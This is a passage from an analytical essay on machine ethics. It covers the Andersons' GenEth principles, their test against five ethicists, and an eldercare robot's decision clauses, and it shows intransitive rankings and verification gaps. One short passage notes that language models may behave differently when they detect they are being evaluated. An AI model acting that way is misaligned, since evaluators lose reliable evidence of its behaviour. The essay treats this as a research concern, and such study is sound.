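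The principle always reproduces the verdicts it was trained on, so an ethicist's disagreement on a training question is evidence that the case lacked the general agreement it was supposed to have. Disagreement on a new question may mean that the program generalized badly. Both are worth knowing, but the 88% figure combines the results from the two kinds of question.

The trial had 17 training questions, 17 dilemmas without dissent and 17 dissenting answers. These matching totals don't establish that the ethicists agreed on the training questions and disagreed only on the 11 new ones. If all the dissents were on new questions, the outside ethicists would have agreed with the principle on every training question but in only 27 of 44 answers (61%) on the new ones. If all the dissents were on training questions, agreement would be 75% on those and 100% on the new ones. The Andersons did not calculate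 separate rates for the two groups.

With two options per question, someone tossing a coin would expect to match 56 of the outsiders' 112 answers, while the principle matched 95. The training questions inflate this comparison because the program had already received the answers to them. On the 11 new questions, the principle matched the majority of the five ethicists every time, which coin tosses would do once in 2,048 attempts. If we leave out the project's ethicist, the other four split evenly on six questions, so those questions have no majority to match. All six could be among the new questions, which would leave five, and coin tosses would match the majority on all five once in 32 attempts.

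So the principles probably did better than chance, but this is a low standard for a machine that looks after people. A principle that gave the wrong answer in one new case out of ten would still answer all 11 questions correctly about 31% of the time. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, the Andersons would have needed correct answers to all of 59 new questions, drawn at random from the situations the machine will face. The 11 questions were also divided among four principles. Only two tested the driving principle, and random guessing would get both right 25% of the time.

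### The two new driving questions

In one of these questions, a driver who is alone sees a bale of hay in the lane and starts to brake. This is Case 4 without the vehicle close behind. If the car will stop in time whoever is in control, the two actions differ only on autonomy, and leaving the driver in charge has the differences (0, 0, 2, 0, 0). Case 1, in which the driver moves into a clear lane, has the same numbers. The question was new to the ethicists, but the principle had already been trained on a case with those numbers. The question could still show whether the numbers captured what mattered in the scene, but it did not test the principle's clauses.

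The other question, about mild speeding, is more puzzling. The Andersons did not publish its scores. In the training cases, the driver on the way to the hospital scored −1 on the speed limit and the driver far above the limit scored −2, so −1 seems right for mild speeding, with 1 for taking control. The principle's answer depends on the gap between these two scores:

| Gap on the speed limit | Leaving the driver in charge | Taking control | Result |
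| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Satisfies no clause | Satisfies clause 4 | Take control |
| 1 | Satisfies clause 5 | Satisfies clause 4 | Tie |
| 0 | Satisfies clause 5 | Satisfies no clause | Do not take control |

With the natural scores, the car takes control from a driver who is slightly over the speed limit. It leaves the driver in control only if mild speeding is scored as zero. I would expect most ethicists to leave the driver in control, yet the Andersons reported that a majority agreed with the system on every question. Perhaps most of the five ethicists did approve of taking control. Otherwise, whoever scored the question must have scored mild speeding as zero or counted a tie as agreement.

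A person has to turn each test question into numbers before applying the principle, and a difference of one or two points can change the answer. Someone who knows which answer the ethicists are likely to give could unintentionally choose numbers that produce it. Having people outside the project assign the numbers before anyone collects the ethicists' verdicts would fix this.

Neither question involves the conflicts that cause most of the driving principle's ties. If the Andersons had asked about a person in the road and a clear lane beside the car, all five ethicists would probably have said the car should swerve. The principle would have ranked the two actions equally, and the test has no rule for scoring a tie. The twelve questions that come from checking each clause's unbounded duties would have made a much harder test than the six training cases.

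### The case against moral Turing tests

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that a test of this kind is not enough to evaluate an autonomous system ethically. They think its basic mistake is relying on imitation. A system could pass by deception or with inadequate reasoning, and comparing it with humans could hold it to a lower moral standard than it can meet.

Deception is not much of a worry with GenEth, because a list of clauses cannot detect a test and change in response, and a CPB robot acts on the same principle that was tested. It is a more realistic concern with language models, which may respond differently if their input reveals that they are being evaluated. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026), which evaluates ethical reasoning in a dozen AI systems, includes a separate condition in which the researchers tell the systems about the test,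 to check whether their performance stays stable.

The objection about inadequate reasoning is more serious, and the driving questions illustrate it. With the natural scores for mild speeding, the weights and the fixed ranking that also fit the six training cases give the same answers as the five clauses to all eight driving questions, so all three would get the same mark. But they do not all agree about an extremely fast trip to a hospital, and the questionnaire cannot reveal this difference because it includes no such case. In GenEth's favor, anyone can read the clauses to see what the principle relies on, which the answers alone would not show.

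The objection about low standards applies only partly to the Andersons. In the 2021 interview by Anderson and colleagues, Susan Anderson complained that AI researchers were biased toward reproducing human thinking and even human values. "We are not ideal beings!" she said, adding that we can do better than model human behavior. The test is consistent with this because it asks ethicists which action is preferable, which may differ from what they or anyone else would do. But it still treats their answer as the best possible one. If a principle drew attention to something the ethicists had overlooked, they would mark it wrong, at least until someone went back and discussed the case with them.

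Arnold and Scheutz recommend verification instead. They want designers to make a system's behavior transparent and represent explicitly how it makes decisions from norms, so that people can establish in advance what it will do. GenEth's principles are well suited to this. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) discusses the Ethical Turing Test alongside work by Dennis and colleagues on a robot component that simulates the outcomes of possible actions and selects the most ethical one. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the component so that they could verify it with a model checker, a program that exhaustively checks whether a system's possible behavior meets a specification.

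The driving principle is also small enough to check exhaustively. A short program could run through all 3,645 combinations in the take-control dilemma and list every tie in which only one action prevents an injury. This would find the swerving problem without an ethicist having to think of it.

But somebody has to specify that such a tie is a fault. Tolmeijer et al. (2020) point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* that proving a system behaves correctly assumes that a correct and widely accepted specification already exists. The Andersons were trying to produce such a specification, so verification could not have replaced their test. Verification can show that a car follows its principle, or that the principle has a desired property, while a comparison with ethicists provides evidence about whether the principle is acceptable. I think designers need both and should verify first, because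 a machine can check thousands of combinations with little effort and ethicists' time is scarce.

Tolmeijer et al. list the public and the law as possible standards besides experts. The law is more definite but doesn't cover most everyday behavior. Lying, for example, is legal in most contexts, but people would be outraged if their machines constantly deceived them. In the speeding question, the driver is breaking the law, but that doesn't settle whether the car should take over.

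Tolmeijer et al. also caution against overstating these difficulties, since hard dilemmas are rare in ordinary life and people largely agree about how to behave in many domains. The Andersons' trial only partly supports this. The outsiders were unanimous on 17 dilemmas but split evenly on six, even though the test was built largely from cases that were supposed to be clear. Even so, the trial was more than many projects attempted. According to Tolmeijer et al., some machine ethics researchers do no formal evaluation and only describe a few scenarios in which their system gives reasonable results.

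### Comparing language models with experts

Language models can answer a dilemma in several paragraphs, so researchers now often compare whole answers instead of choices between two actions. In *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 196 cases, mostly about research ethics, on matters such as authorship, informed consent and conflicts of interest. Each case has a published expert opinion. The team used 51 of the cases to test four models that newer ones have since overtaken, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

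The models wrote their answers under five headings, from an introduction to the key takeaways. The researchers then scored each answer's similarity to the expert's text, using a weighted average of four measures. Similarity of meaning, as estimated by a language-processing program, had slightly more than half the weight, and the other measures compared words and phrases. Average scores ranged from 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.45 for GPT-4o-mini. All four models scored lowest on the section that proposes a resolution, averaging between 0.25 and 0.30.

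These results can't be compared with the Andersons' much higher 88%, because these scores depend on how closely a model's wording matches the expert's. Two answers can share nearly all their words even if one recommends listing a student as an author and the other recommends against it. A model could also reach the expert's conclusion in different words and get a low score. The low scores for proposed resolutions could therefore mean that the models gave different advice, or just that good advice can be phrased in many ways.

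Du and colleagues ranked ten answers by hand and kept the measures that came closest to that ranking. They then used 20 more answers to help set the weights. This links the score to the researchers' own view of which answers were good, but not to whether an ethicist would accept the recommendation.

They also collected answers from four people without expertise. These answers were much less similar to the experts' texts in wording than the models' answers were, but almost as similar in meaning. Part of the gap in wording may exist because language models had reorganized the expert opinions under the five headings before the comparison, which could have made the texts read more like a model's answer.

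The bigger limitation is that Du and colleagues have only one expert opinion per case, so we can't tell how closely a second expert would have matched the first. If two experts typically scored 0.5 against each other, a model at 0.45 would be doing very well. In the Andersons' trial, four of the outside ethicists answered every question, so we can work out that the best possible score with them was 85%.

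Other evaluations, like MoReBench, avoid a fixed answer. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* uses human raters and, in one part, asks two AI systems to judge and rank the answers of others. Evaluating without a fixed answer suits dilemmas with several defensible answers. It is less suitable for a robot, because the robot has to choose one action and its designers need to know how often it will act in a way ethicists would reject.

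Ethical skill also includes questioning the available options, which neither approach captures well. In the Hastings Center's *What If AI Could Be a Bioethics Scholar*, a bioethicist describes giving an AI program a case about a patient who refuses a low-risk, high-benefit treatment. Within seconds the program identified the principles in conflict and recommended respecting the refusal if the patient can make the decision. The Andersons' medical principle gives the same answer when a refusal is fully autonomous. The bioethicist was not satisfied, because in their view finding a solution is often secondary in this work, and wanted to know whether an AI can see the world as needing revision. In the Andersons' treatment questions, the worker can only try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal. An ethicist at the bedside might first ask why the patient is refusing and whether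 the hospital could offer something else.

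## Running a robot by the principle

The principle can only compare two rows of duty values. To run a robot by it, someone also has to turn what the robot senses into those rows, and to keep doing so as the situation changes. In the Andersons' eldercare robot, a second learned component does this job. Liao and colleagues describe how the robot gets from its sensors to an action:

1. The robot reduces the state of the world to ten perceptions, each either true or false.
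2. A decision tree converts the perceptions into an action matrix, a table with a row for each of the robot's six possible actions and a column for each of its seven duties.
3. A sorting routine ranks the actions, using the principle to compare two at a time.
4. The robot carries out the action at the top.

Two of the perceptions are that the robot's battery is low and that it is fully charged. Five are about medication and warnings: it is time for a reminder, the robot has reminded the patient, the patient has refused the medication, the robot has warned the patient, and the patient has ignored a warning. The other three are that the patient has been immobile for a long time, that the patient is not interacting, and that the robot has engaged the patient. Some perceptions come from sensors, and others come partly from information that people enter beforehand, such as when a medicine is due.

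The six actions are:

- **charge** the battery
- **remind** the patient that a medicine is due, fetch it and bring it over
- **engage** a patient who has been immobile for some time
- **warn** a patient who refuses medication or does not respond that the robot will notify an overseer
- **notify** the overseer
- **seek task**, which means returning to a waiting position when there is nothing to do

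In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz present the software as three layers. CPB chooses the action, Playful turns it into behavior, and NAOqi, the Nao's own system software, operates the sensors and motors. Michael Anderson told the Great Bend Tribune, in *Will your family robot share your family's values*, that the robot works out the right thing to do "every hundredth of second". The team's technical figure was about ten times a second, still fast enough to respond when a patient changes their mind.

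Ten true-or-false perceptions allow 1,024 combinations, though some are impossible, and each matrix contains 42 numbers. The project's ethicist filled in the matrices for example situations, and a learning program generalized from these to the remaining situations, producing the decision tree. The robot's behavior therefore depends on two generalizations, the tree and the principle. The Andersons wanted a consensus of ethicists behind the principle, but the tree rests on one ethicist's examples.

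### The ten clauses

The project's ethicist used GenEth to develop the robot's duties. The numbers in the table are lower bounds on the differences. A positive number under "Harm" means the first action does more to protect the patient from harm.

| Clause | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Non-interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
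| 2 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −1 |

The seven duties are to keep commitments, stay ready for work, protect the patient from harm, do the patient good, avoid long periods without interaction, respect the patient's autonomy, and prevent long immobility. A bound of −4 has no effect, because scores run from −2 to 2 and the difference between two scores can't be lower than −4. The bound of −2 on good also has no effect if good only ranges from −1 to 1, as it does in the published matrices.

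Most clauses favor an action for doing better on one duty, provided that it doesn't do too badly on the others. Clause 4 favors doing more good, clause 8 keeping a commitment, and clause 9 a large gain in readiness, even if the patient loses some benefit. Clause 5 accepts an action even if it does better on no duty, as long as it is no worse than the alternative on anything except readiness, where it may be worse by 1.

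Clause 7 lets any improvement on harm outweigh any loss of autonomy, as long as the action is no worse on immobility and at most 1 worse on commitments. By contrast, MedEthEx learned that a fully autonomous refusal should stand even if the patient will die. The robot has no perception of whether a refusal is autonomous, so its principle cannot make that exception. The robot also responds more mildly, by warning the patient or telling an overseer, who can still respect the refusal.

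Clause 1 is more worrying. It favors any action that scores at least 2 higher on immobility and no more than 1 lower on commitments than the alternative, however much harm the action does. Suppose one action gets the patient moving but causes severe harm (1 on immobility, −2 on harm), and another leaves the patient immobile but prevents severe harm (−1 and 2). All else equal, clause 1 favors the first. No clause favors the second, because none allows a difference of −2 on immobility. The driving principle's broad clauses often produced ties, but here the robot would choose the harmful action.

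### A patient refuses medication

Liao and colleagues work through a situation in which four perceptions are true: it is time for medication, the robot has reminded the patient, the patient has refused, and the battery is fully charged. The decision tree gives the matrix below. Every action scores 0 on non-interaction and immobility, so the table omits those columns.

| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
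| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Only warning and notifying do anything about the refusal, so they score 1 on harm and the other actions score −1. Warning and notifying both go against the patient's wishes, notifying more strongly. Some entries are harder to explain. For example, another reminder scores −1 on honoring commitments, perhaps because the robot has already given the one it owed.

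The principle ranks the actions in the order warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind. Subtracting each row from the one ranked just above it shows why. The differences list all seven duties, in the same order as the clauses:

| Comparison | Difference | Clauses satisfied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warn over notify | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 3 and 5 |
| Notify over seek task | (0, 1, 2, −2, 0, −2, 0) | 7 |
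| Seek task over charge | (0, −2, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 |
| Charge over engage | (0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 5 |
| Engage over remind | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 5 and 8 |

Liao and colleagues also say that clause 8 ranks charge above engage, but that clause requires a gain of 1 on commitments, where the two actions are equal. The mistake doesn't affect the ranking. In each of the 15 possible pairs, the principle ranks one action above the other, and these rankings all fit a single order, so any sorting method will put warn first.

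The robot warns the patient because warning is at the top of its current list, not because it planned to remind, then warn, then notify. If the patient ignores the warning, the robot's perceptions change, the tree produces a new matrix, and the robot sorts the actions again. It then notifies only if the tree has changed the scores enough to put notify first.

Anderson and colleagues' slides show an earlier stage, with a matrix that apparently describes the moment when a reminder falls due. Reminding scores 1 on commitments and every other action scores −1, while harm is 0 for every action. Clause 8 ranks remind above each of the other five. The full order under the ten clauses is remind, seek task, charge, engage, warn, notify. Warn and notify, which came first after the refusal, come last here because they interfere with the patient without preventing any harm. The Andersons wanted the robot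 to work this way, with the same principle recommending different actions as the facts change.

### How much depends on the matrix

A small change in the matrix can alter what the robot does. If the tree gave warn a harm score of 0 instead of 1 after the refusal, clause 7 would rank notify above warn, and the robot would report the patient without a warning. An ethicist who inspected only the principle would not notice this, since all ten clauses would be the same.

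The tree also treats all medicines alike, because none of the ten perceptions records which medicine the patient has refused. The same four true perceptions give the same matrix for a vitamin tablet and a heart drug. The 2010 Nao prototype distinguished between medicines better, because it calculated harm from a medicine's maximum effect and the hours until that effect would occur. A designer could restore the distinction by adding a perception such as "missing this dose is dangerous", but each new perception doubles the number of combinations the tree has to cover.

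The perceptions can also contradict each other. Liao and colleagues consider a robot that registers its battery as both low and fully charged. The existing version treats perceptions as facts and cannot detect the conflict. They add a perception that the battery is abnormal, and rules that discard "fully charged" when it is. With the battery treated as low, charging scores 2 on readiness, reminding and engaging score −2, and the rest of the matrix stays the same.

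Warn still comes first, but the order below it has changed. Liao and colleagues write that the same rules apply as before, yet clause 9 now puts charge above seek task because charging does better on readiness by 3. Clause 4 still puts seek task above charge, so the two are tied. The tie makes no difference while a refusal needs attention. When nothing urgent is happening, the same gap between them could leave both at the top, and a robot with a low battery could wait for work instead of charging.

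### A ranking that goes in a circle

Sorting actions depends on transitivity, which means that if action A is preferable to B, and B to C, then A must also be preferable to C. In 2015, Anderson and Anderson wrote that a principle can define a "transitive binary relation" that divides a robot's actions into ranked groups of equally preferable actions. GenEth's learning algorithm does not ensure transitivity. It checks that the principle gives the right answer for each training pair, but not that the principle's rankings of three actions are transitive.

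The ten clauses do not always define a transitive relation. Consider three actions with these scores:

| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Non-interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Action a gets the patient moving, at the cost of some harm and some loss of autonomy. Action b prevents harm and respects the patient's wishes but leaves the patient immobile. Action c is neutral on all three. The principle compares them as follows:

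| Comparison | Difference | Clause satisfied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a over b | (0, 0, −2, 0, 0, −2, 2) | 1 |
| b over c | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, −1) | 10 |
| c over a | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, −1) | 10 |

No clause supports the reverse of any of these, so they are not ties. Each action is strictly worse than one of the others, so none is best.

The robot will still choose something, but its choice depends on the order in which the program compares the actions. Suppose the program keeps the best action found so far and compares it with the next on the list. If the list is a, b, c, then a beats b and c beats a, so the robot does c. If the list is b, c, a, the robot does a, and if it is c, a, b, the robot does b. The last action on the list wins, so a programmer who put the list in alphabetical order would unknowingly be making an ethical decision.

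The circle arises because clauses use thresholds. Going from a to c loses 1 on immobility and gains 1 on harm, which clause 10 allows. Going from c to b is the same trade again. But going from a to b loses 2 on immobility, which is enough to trigger clause 1, and that clause rules out the change regardless of harm.

The weighted sums that the Andersons rejected can't have this problem, because they give each action a single total, and totals can always be ranked. Clauses handled the medical cases better, but they allow the circle because they can set a separate threshold for each duty.

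The problem isn't limited to immobility. A second circle involves only readiness and good, two duties that the robot has to balance all day:

- Charging a low battery scores 2 on readiness and −1 on good.
- A task that helps the patient but drains the battery scores −2 on readiness and 1 on good.
- A task that is neutral on both duties scores 0 and 0.

Clause 9 ranks charging above the helpful task, and clause 4 ranks the helpful task above the neutral one and the neutral task above charging. Again, no clause supports the reverse of any of these rankings.

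Transitivity can also fail without a circle. Suppose one action breaks a commitment and prevents harm, scoring −1 and 1 on those duties, while another keeps the commitment and allows the harm, scoring 1 and −1. Under clause 7, the first action is preferable to a neutral action, and the neutral action is preferable to the second. But when the first and second are compared directly, neither is preferable under the principle. The first action's difference of −2 on commitments is below the minimum in every clause. When the second is compared with the first, only clauses 1 and 2 allow its loss on harm, and both require a gain on immobility.

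This is very close to Ross's example of breaking an appointment to prevent a serious accident. He thought it obvious that the person should break the promise, but the robot's principle gives no answer, even with the harm scores at their maximum. The commitment scores are also realistic, since reminding scores 1 in the slides' matrix and every other action scores −1. If a patient began choking just as a reminder came due and the tree didn't change those scores, no clause could favor notifying the overseer over giving the reminder.

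None of this shows that the robot ever behaved badly. The circles matter only if the decision tree produces such scores for the robot's six actions in some situation, which still has to be checked. The published matrices don't settle this. They contain only zeros for non-interaction and immobility, so the first circle cannot appear in them. The second circle requires a neutral task that scores 0 on good, and no action in the matrices has that score.

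Anyone with the tree could easily run the check. A program could generate the matrix for each of the 1,024 combinations of perceptions, compare all 15 pairs of actions in each (15,360 comparisons), and look for circles and for pairs without an answer. If it found the first circle, an ethicist could enter a verdict that b is preferable to a, and GenEth would have to tighten clause 1. Designers would need to repeat the check after each change, because a new clause could create a new circle.

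### The simulation and the Nao robot

The Andersons' fullest account of such a robot at work is a fictional story in their 2015 paper about EthEl, a robot who looks after the residents of an assisted-living facility. She charges her batteries until they are full enough, then goes from resident to resident offering help. She reminds a man to take a medicine that will make him more comfortable, but he is busy talking and says he will take it later, and she accepts this. When she reminds him again, he will soon be in much pain without the medicine. He ignores her, so she tells a nurse. She goes back to her corner when her batteries run low.

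The scenario shows clearly what the Andersons wanted, but it contains no measurements. EthEl can also do more than the robot they built. She fetches a book and offers to carry messages, neither of which is among the six actions.

The work began with a simulated Nao and then moved to a physical one. According to the Great Bend Tribune, Berenz, who works at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, put the program into a Nao, a plastic robot just under two feet tall that sold for about $9,000. The Andersons had started with the three duties from their medical cases and later expanded the list to seven.

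The two versions showed that a program can turn perceptions into a matrix, sort the actions by a learned principle, and pass the top-ranked action to software that moves a robot, quickly enough to respond to changes. This was worth showing because very few people had built anything like it. In *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), researchers wrote that the Andersons' work and their own earlier project were, to their knowledge, the only cases of robots equipped with a set of moral principles. They considered the two approaches complementary, since the Andersons were developing ways to extract ethical rules and the researchers were working on a control architecture that makes a robot follow the rules it is given.

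There is much less evidence about whether the robot chose well. In their summary of the 2018 work, Anderson and colleagues report that they implemented the approach in a simulated and a real robot "functioning in the domain of eldercare". They mention neither patients nor independent judges, and Liao and colleagues don't report a trial with either. The test with five ethicists came earlier and covered other principles, so its 88% agreement does not apply to these ten clauses.

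A trial with patients would need safeguards, but a test with outside ethicists would cost little. The researchers could film the robot in 50 situations, stop each film just before it acts, and ask ethicists who weren't involved in the project to choose among the six actions. This would test the tree and the principle together. If the ethicists disagreed with the robot, the researchers could check the matrix to see whether the scores or the clauses caused the disagreement.

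Michael Anderson has also used a more capable machine, PAL Robotics' TIAGo, to develop and test some of his ethical theories, according to the company's *Ethics and Robotics with Dr Anderson*. TIAGo is a mobile robot with an arm. A larger robot could fetch medicine more easily than a Nao, but it would need the same tree and principle, or better ones, to decide when to do so.

### Reading ethics from the world

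In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, the computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher discuss the eldercare robot and several other systems that reason about ethics. They ask what would make such systems hard to build even if philosophers agreed about ethics.

Dennis and Fisher's main criticism is that these projects take the hardest step for granted, which is working out from sensor data whether harm is likely or a person's autonomy is at stake. A program needs this information before it can weigh harm against autonomy. They found that the published case studies either use very simple methods to get it or have an outside source supply it in a convenient form. The decision tree is one of these simple methods. It starts from perceptions such as "refused medication", which may not fit a real conversation. A patient who says "not now, dear" may have refused,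 postponed, or not understood, and the rest of the system depends on which of these the robot registers.

They also doubt that a single technique could assess every feature. A simulation can predict whether a robot will collide with someone, but it is little use for judging a risk to free will. Sometimes a robot would have to find out more before acting. Dennis and Fisher imagine a home-support robot whose owner smokes. It might first confirm that the owner knows the dangers, and then let the owner smoke. The eldercare robot would also benefit from asking a question like this, but none of its six actions is to ask why a patient is refusing.

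Their second point is that the list of features mixes very different kinds of things. "Readiness" is mostly about how much charge the robot has, while "good" is far more abstract. They think researchers don't know what makes a feature suitable, whether some features belong under others, or how to record severity and uncertainty.

The Andersons' partial answer is that a robot stays ready so that it can help its user later. But this suggests that readiness and good overlap, while the principle treats them as independent. A robot that charges now to help later gets credit for readiness and a penalty on good, although both scores are about helping the patient. The right balance depends on how soon someone is likely to need the robot, which isn't one of the robot's perceptions.

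Third, rules this complex need formal verification. Dennis and Fisher write that even this fairly simple case study divides the space of options into 13 regions. (Liao and colleagues print ten clauses, so the two papers may be counting different things or different versions.) Dennis and Fisher see two possible sources of error, since people may implement the stated rules incorrectly or the rules may fail to express our values. The circles are the second kind of error, because a program could implement all ten clauses perfectly and still have no best action to choose.

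Dennis and Fisher later worked on a project that did verify a robot's ethical reasoning. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues added an ethical layer to an ordinary robot controller. The layer simulates the consequences of possible actions, chooses among them by explicit logical rules, and records its reasoning for later scrutiny. It can also generate its own plans when doing nothing would put someone at risk. They used Asimov's laws as the rules, only because these are familiar and simple, and tried the system on real robots in a small case study. A model checker then confirmed that the decision-making component obeys the laws. They describe the system as the first robot controller with formally verified ethical reasoning.

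Bremner and colleagues caution that no one can prove a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons given the information it has. The same limit would apply to the eldercare robot. Verification could show that no combination of perceptions leads to a circle, or that the robot never prefers a severely harmful action just because it gets the patient moving. It could not show that the patient has really refused, or that a harm score of −1 is right for this patient and this medicine.

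## Explaining an action by clauses and cases

A patient may ask why the robot has just warned them. The Andersons expected the principle and its cases to provide the answer.

### From the action back to the ethicists

In 2015, Anderson and Anderson described how someone could justify a robot's action:

1. Start with the action the robot chose.
2. Find the clause that ranked it above the alternatives.
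3. Find the training cases behind that clause.
4. Find the origin of those cases, which in this method means the ethicists who agreed on the verdicts.
5. Argue by analogy that the action is right because ethicists preferred a similar action in a similar case.

In a chapter for *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems* (Trappl, 2015), the Andersons call step 2 "action explanation" and the use of cases and their origin "action verification". The second name is too strong, since finding the cases behind a clause doesn't verify that the clause suits the new situation.

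A principle from the same chapter shows how the steps would work. A patient refuses medication, and the robot can either notify an overseer or not. One action is preferable to the other if it meets any of these conditions:

- it does better on preventing harm by at least 1
- it does better on benefit by at least 3
- it is at most 1 worse on harm, 3 worse on benefit and 1 worse on autonomy

In the chapter's example, notifying the overseer scores 1 on preventing harm and −1 on autonomy, while not notifying her scores −1 and 1. Notifying scores 2 higher on preventing harm, so it meets the first condition. If the overseer asks why the robot contacted her, the answer is that doing so prevented harm. If she doubts that preventing harm should outweigh the patient's wishes, someone can show her a case in which ethicists judged that it should.

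The Andersons added that their approach provides a way to assign responsibility for a robot's actions, but they didn't say to whom. The cases can show that an ethicist gave a bad verdict. They are less helpful if the verdicts were fine and the program generalized badly from them, or if the robot misheard the patient.

### What an ethicist can trace at a desk

GenEth's graph links each case to the clause it satisfies, which is the middle part of this route. Anderson and Anderson describe no link from a case to the people who judged it, so someone would have to keep that record separately. The reader also has to make the argument by analogy.

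The link between case and clause leads to the positive case that the clause covers, which explains why the program needed the clause. It doesn't explain the clause's bounds, which come from negative cases that the program has to reject. A negative case satisfies no clause, so the graph has no such link for it.

Clause 5 of the driving principle, the one for ordinary driving, illustrates the problem. It covers Case 1, but that case explains only one of its four bounds:

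| Bound in clause 5 | Verdict that requires a bound on this duty | Loosest bound that would fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lane ≥ −1 | Take control from a driver who weaves (Case 2) | −1 |
| Autonomy ≥ −1 | Leave the driver in charge when he avoids an object (Case 1) | −1 |
| Speed limit ≥ −1 | Take control from a driver far above the limit (Case 5) | −3 |
| Harm ≥ −1 | Take control when the driver is about to hit someone (Case 6) | −1 |

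Of the four bounds in the clause, only the speed-limit bound has a value that comes from the program's search instead of a verdict. A reader can't tell this from the clause, because all four bounds look the same.

GenEth could easily provide this information. It raises a bound only to reject a particular negative case, and it could store that case with the bound. An ethicist could then see which bounds depend on a verdict and which ones the program could have set differently.

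Even the existing links need checking, because the Andersons' published matches swap two of the cases relative to the printed clauses. They pair clause 4, which lets the car take control from a speeding driver, with Case 1, in which the ethicist wanted the car to leave the driver alone. Anyone who cited Case 1 to justify taking control would be citing a verdict against it.

### What the robot could explain

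EthEl, the fictional robot in the Andersons' 2015 scenario, explains to a resident why she cannot let him postpone his medicine again. The robot they built could not explain its actions, and Liao and colleagues traced this to four kinds of knowledge that were still informal and partly implicit:

- how the decision tree relates perceptions to actions
- the ethical consequences of each action, meaning its row of duty values
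- which clauses the robot used to rank two actions
- the cases from which the program had learned those clauses

Two months earlier, Anderson and colleagues had written that principles "can serve as a basis for justification" of a robot's behavior. The two statements are compatible because an engineer could consult the principle, but the robot could not turn it into an answer.

Liao and colleagues' remedy deals mainly with the duty values and the clauses. They leave the last item on the list to future work, saying that they have "not identified nor formally represented" the relation between a principle and its cases. So even with their method, the robot could trace an action to a clause but not to the cases behind it. A person with access to GenEth's records would still have to make the argument by analogy, which gave the case-supported approach much of its appeal.

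### Actions as claims, clauses as attacks

In formal argumentation, an argument has a claim and the assumptions it depends on. One argument attacks another if its claim contradicts one of the other's assumptions. A set of arguments is defensible if none of them attack each other and together they attack every outside argument that attacks any of them.

Liao and colleagues turn each of the robot's options into an argument. The claim is that the robot should do the action, and the assumption is that the action's duty values are acceptable. If a clause ranks another action higher, that action and the clause together attack this assumption. For example, "warning is acceptable, and clause 7 ranks it above charging" attacks the assumption that charging is acceptable.

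They apply this to the patient who has refused medication after a reminder. They leave out reminding again and engaging the patient, because neither satisfies any duty in this situation. The other four actions compare as follows:

| Action | Attacks on it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warn | None | Accepted |
| Notify | Warn, with clause 5 | Rejected |
| Seek task | Warn and notify, both with clause 7 | Rejected |
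| Charge | Warn and notify, both with clause 7; seek task, with clause 4 | Rejected |

We can explain why the robot did not charge its battery by comparing the rows of duty values for warning and charging. Warning scores 1 on protecting the patient from harm and charging scores −1, a difference of 2. Warning is 1 worse on both readiness and autonomy, and the actions are equal on every other duty. Clause 7 requires an improvement of at least 1 on harm and sets no effective limit on lost readiness or autonomy, so warning satisfies it.

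In plain words, the robot could tell the patient that a warning does more to protect her from harm, and that this matters more than its battery or the pressure a warning puts on her. Liao and colleagues leave the duty to do good out of the explanation because both actions score −1 on it. This sensibly keeps the explanation short, because a duty on which two actions score the same cannot be the reason one was chosen.

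The same method can explain the robot's beliefs. When its battery registers as both low and fully charged, the robot can say that it rejected "fully charged" because the accepted perception of a low battery attacks it.

### Ties and circles

An argument map also shows conflicts that a single clause would hide. Suppose the two actions in the notification example differ by only 1 on harm and are equal on benefit. Notifying then meets the first condition, but not notifying meets the third, because it is only 1 worse on harm and does better on autonomy. Whichever action the robot took, it could truthfully cite a condition that would sound like a reason for the choice, although the principle ranks the actions equally.

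In the argument map, the two actions attack each other. Liao and colleagues explain this kind of conflict with a well-known example about Richard Nixon. As a Quaker he was presumably a pacifist, and as a Republican he presumably was not. Each conclusion is defensible, but the two can't be held together. They call such a conclusion "credulously" justified, whereas a "skeptically" justified one belongs to every defensible set of conclusions. A robot that made this distinction could report that its choice was one of two equally good options.

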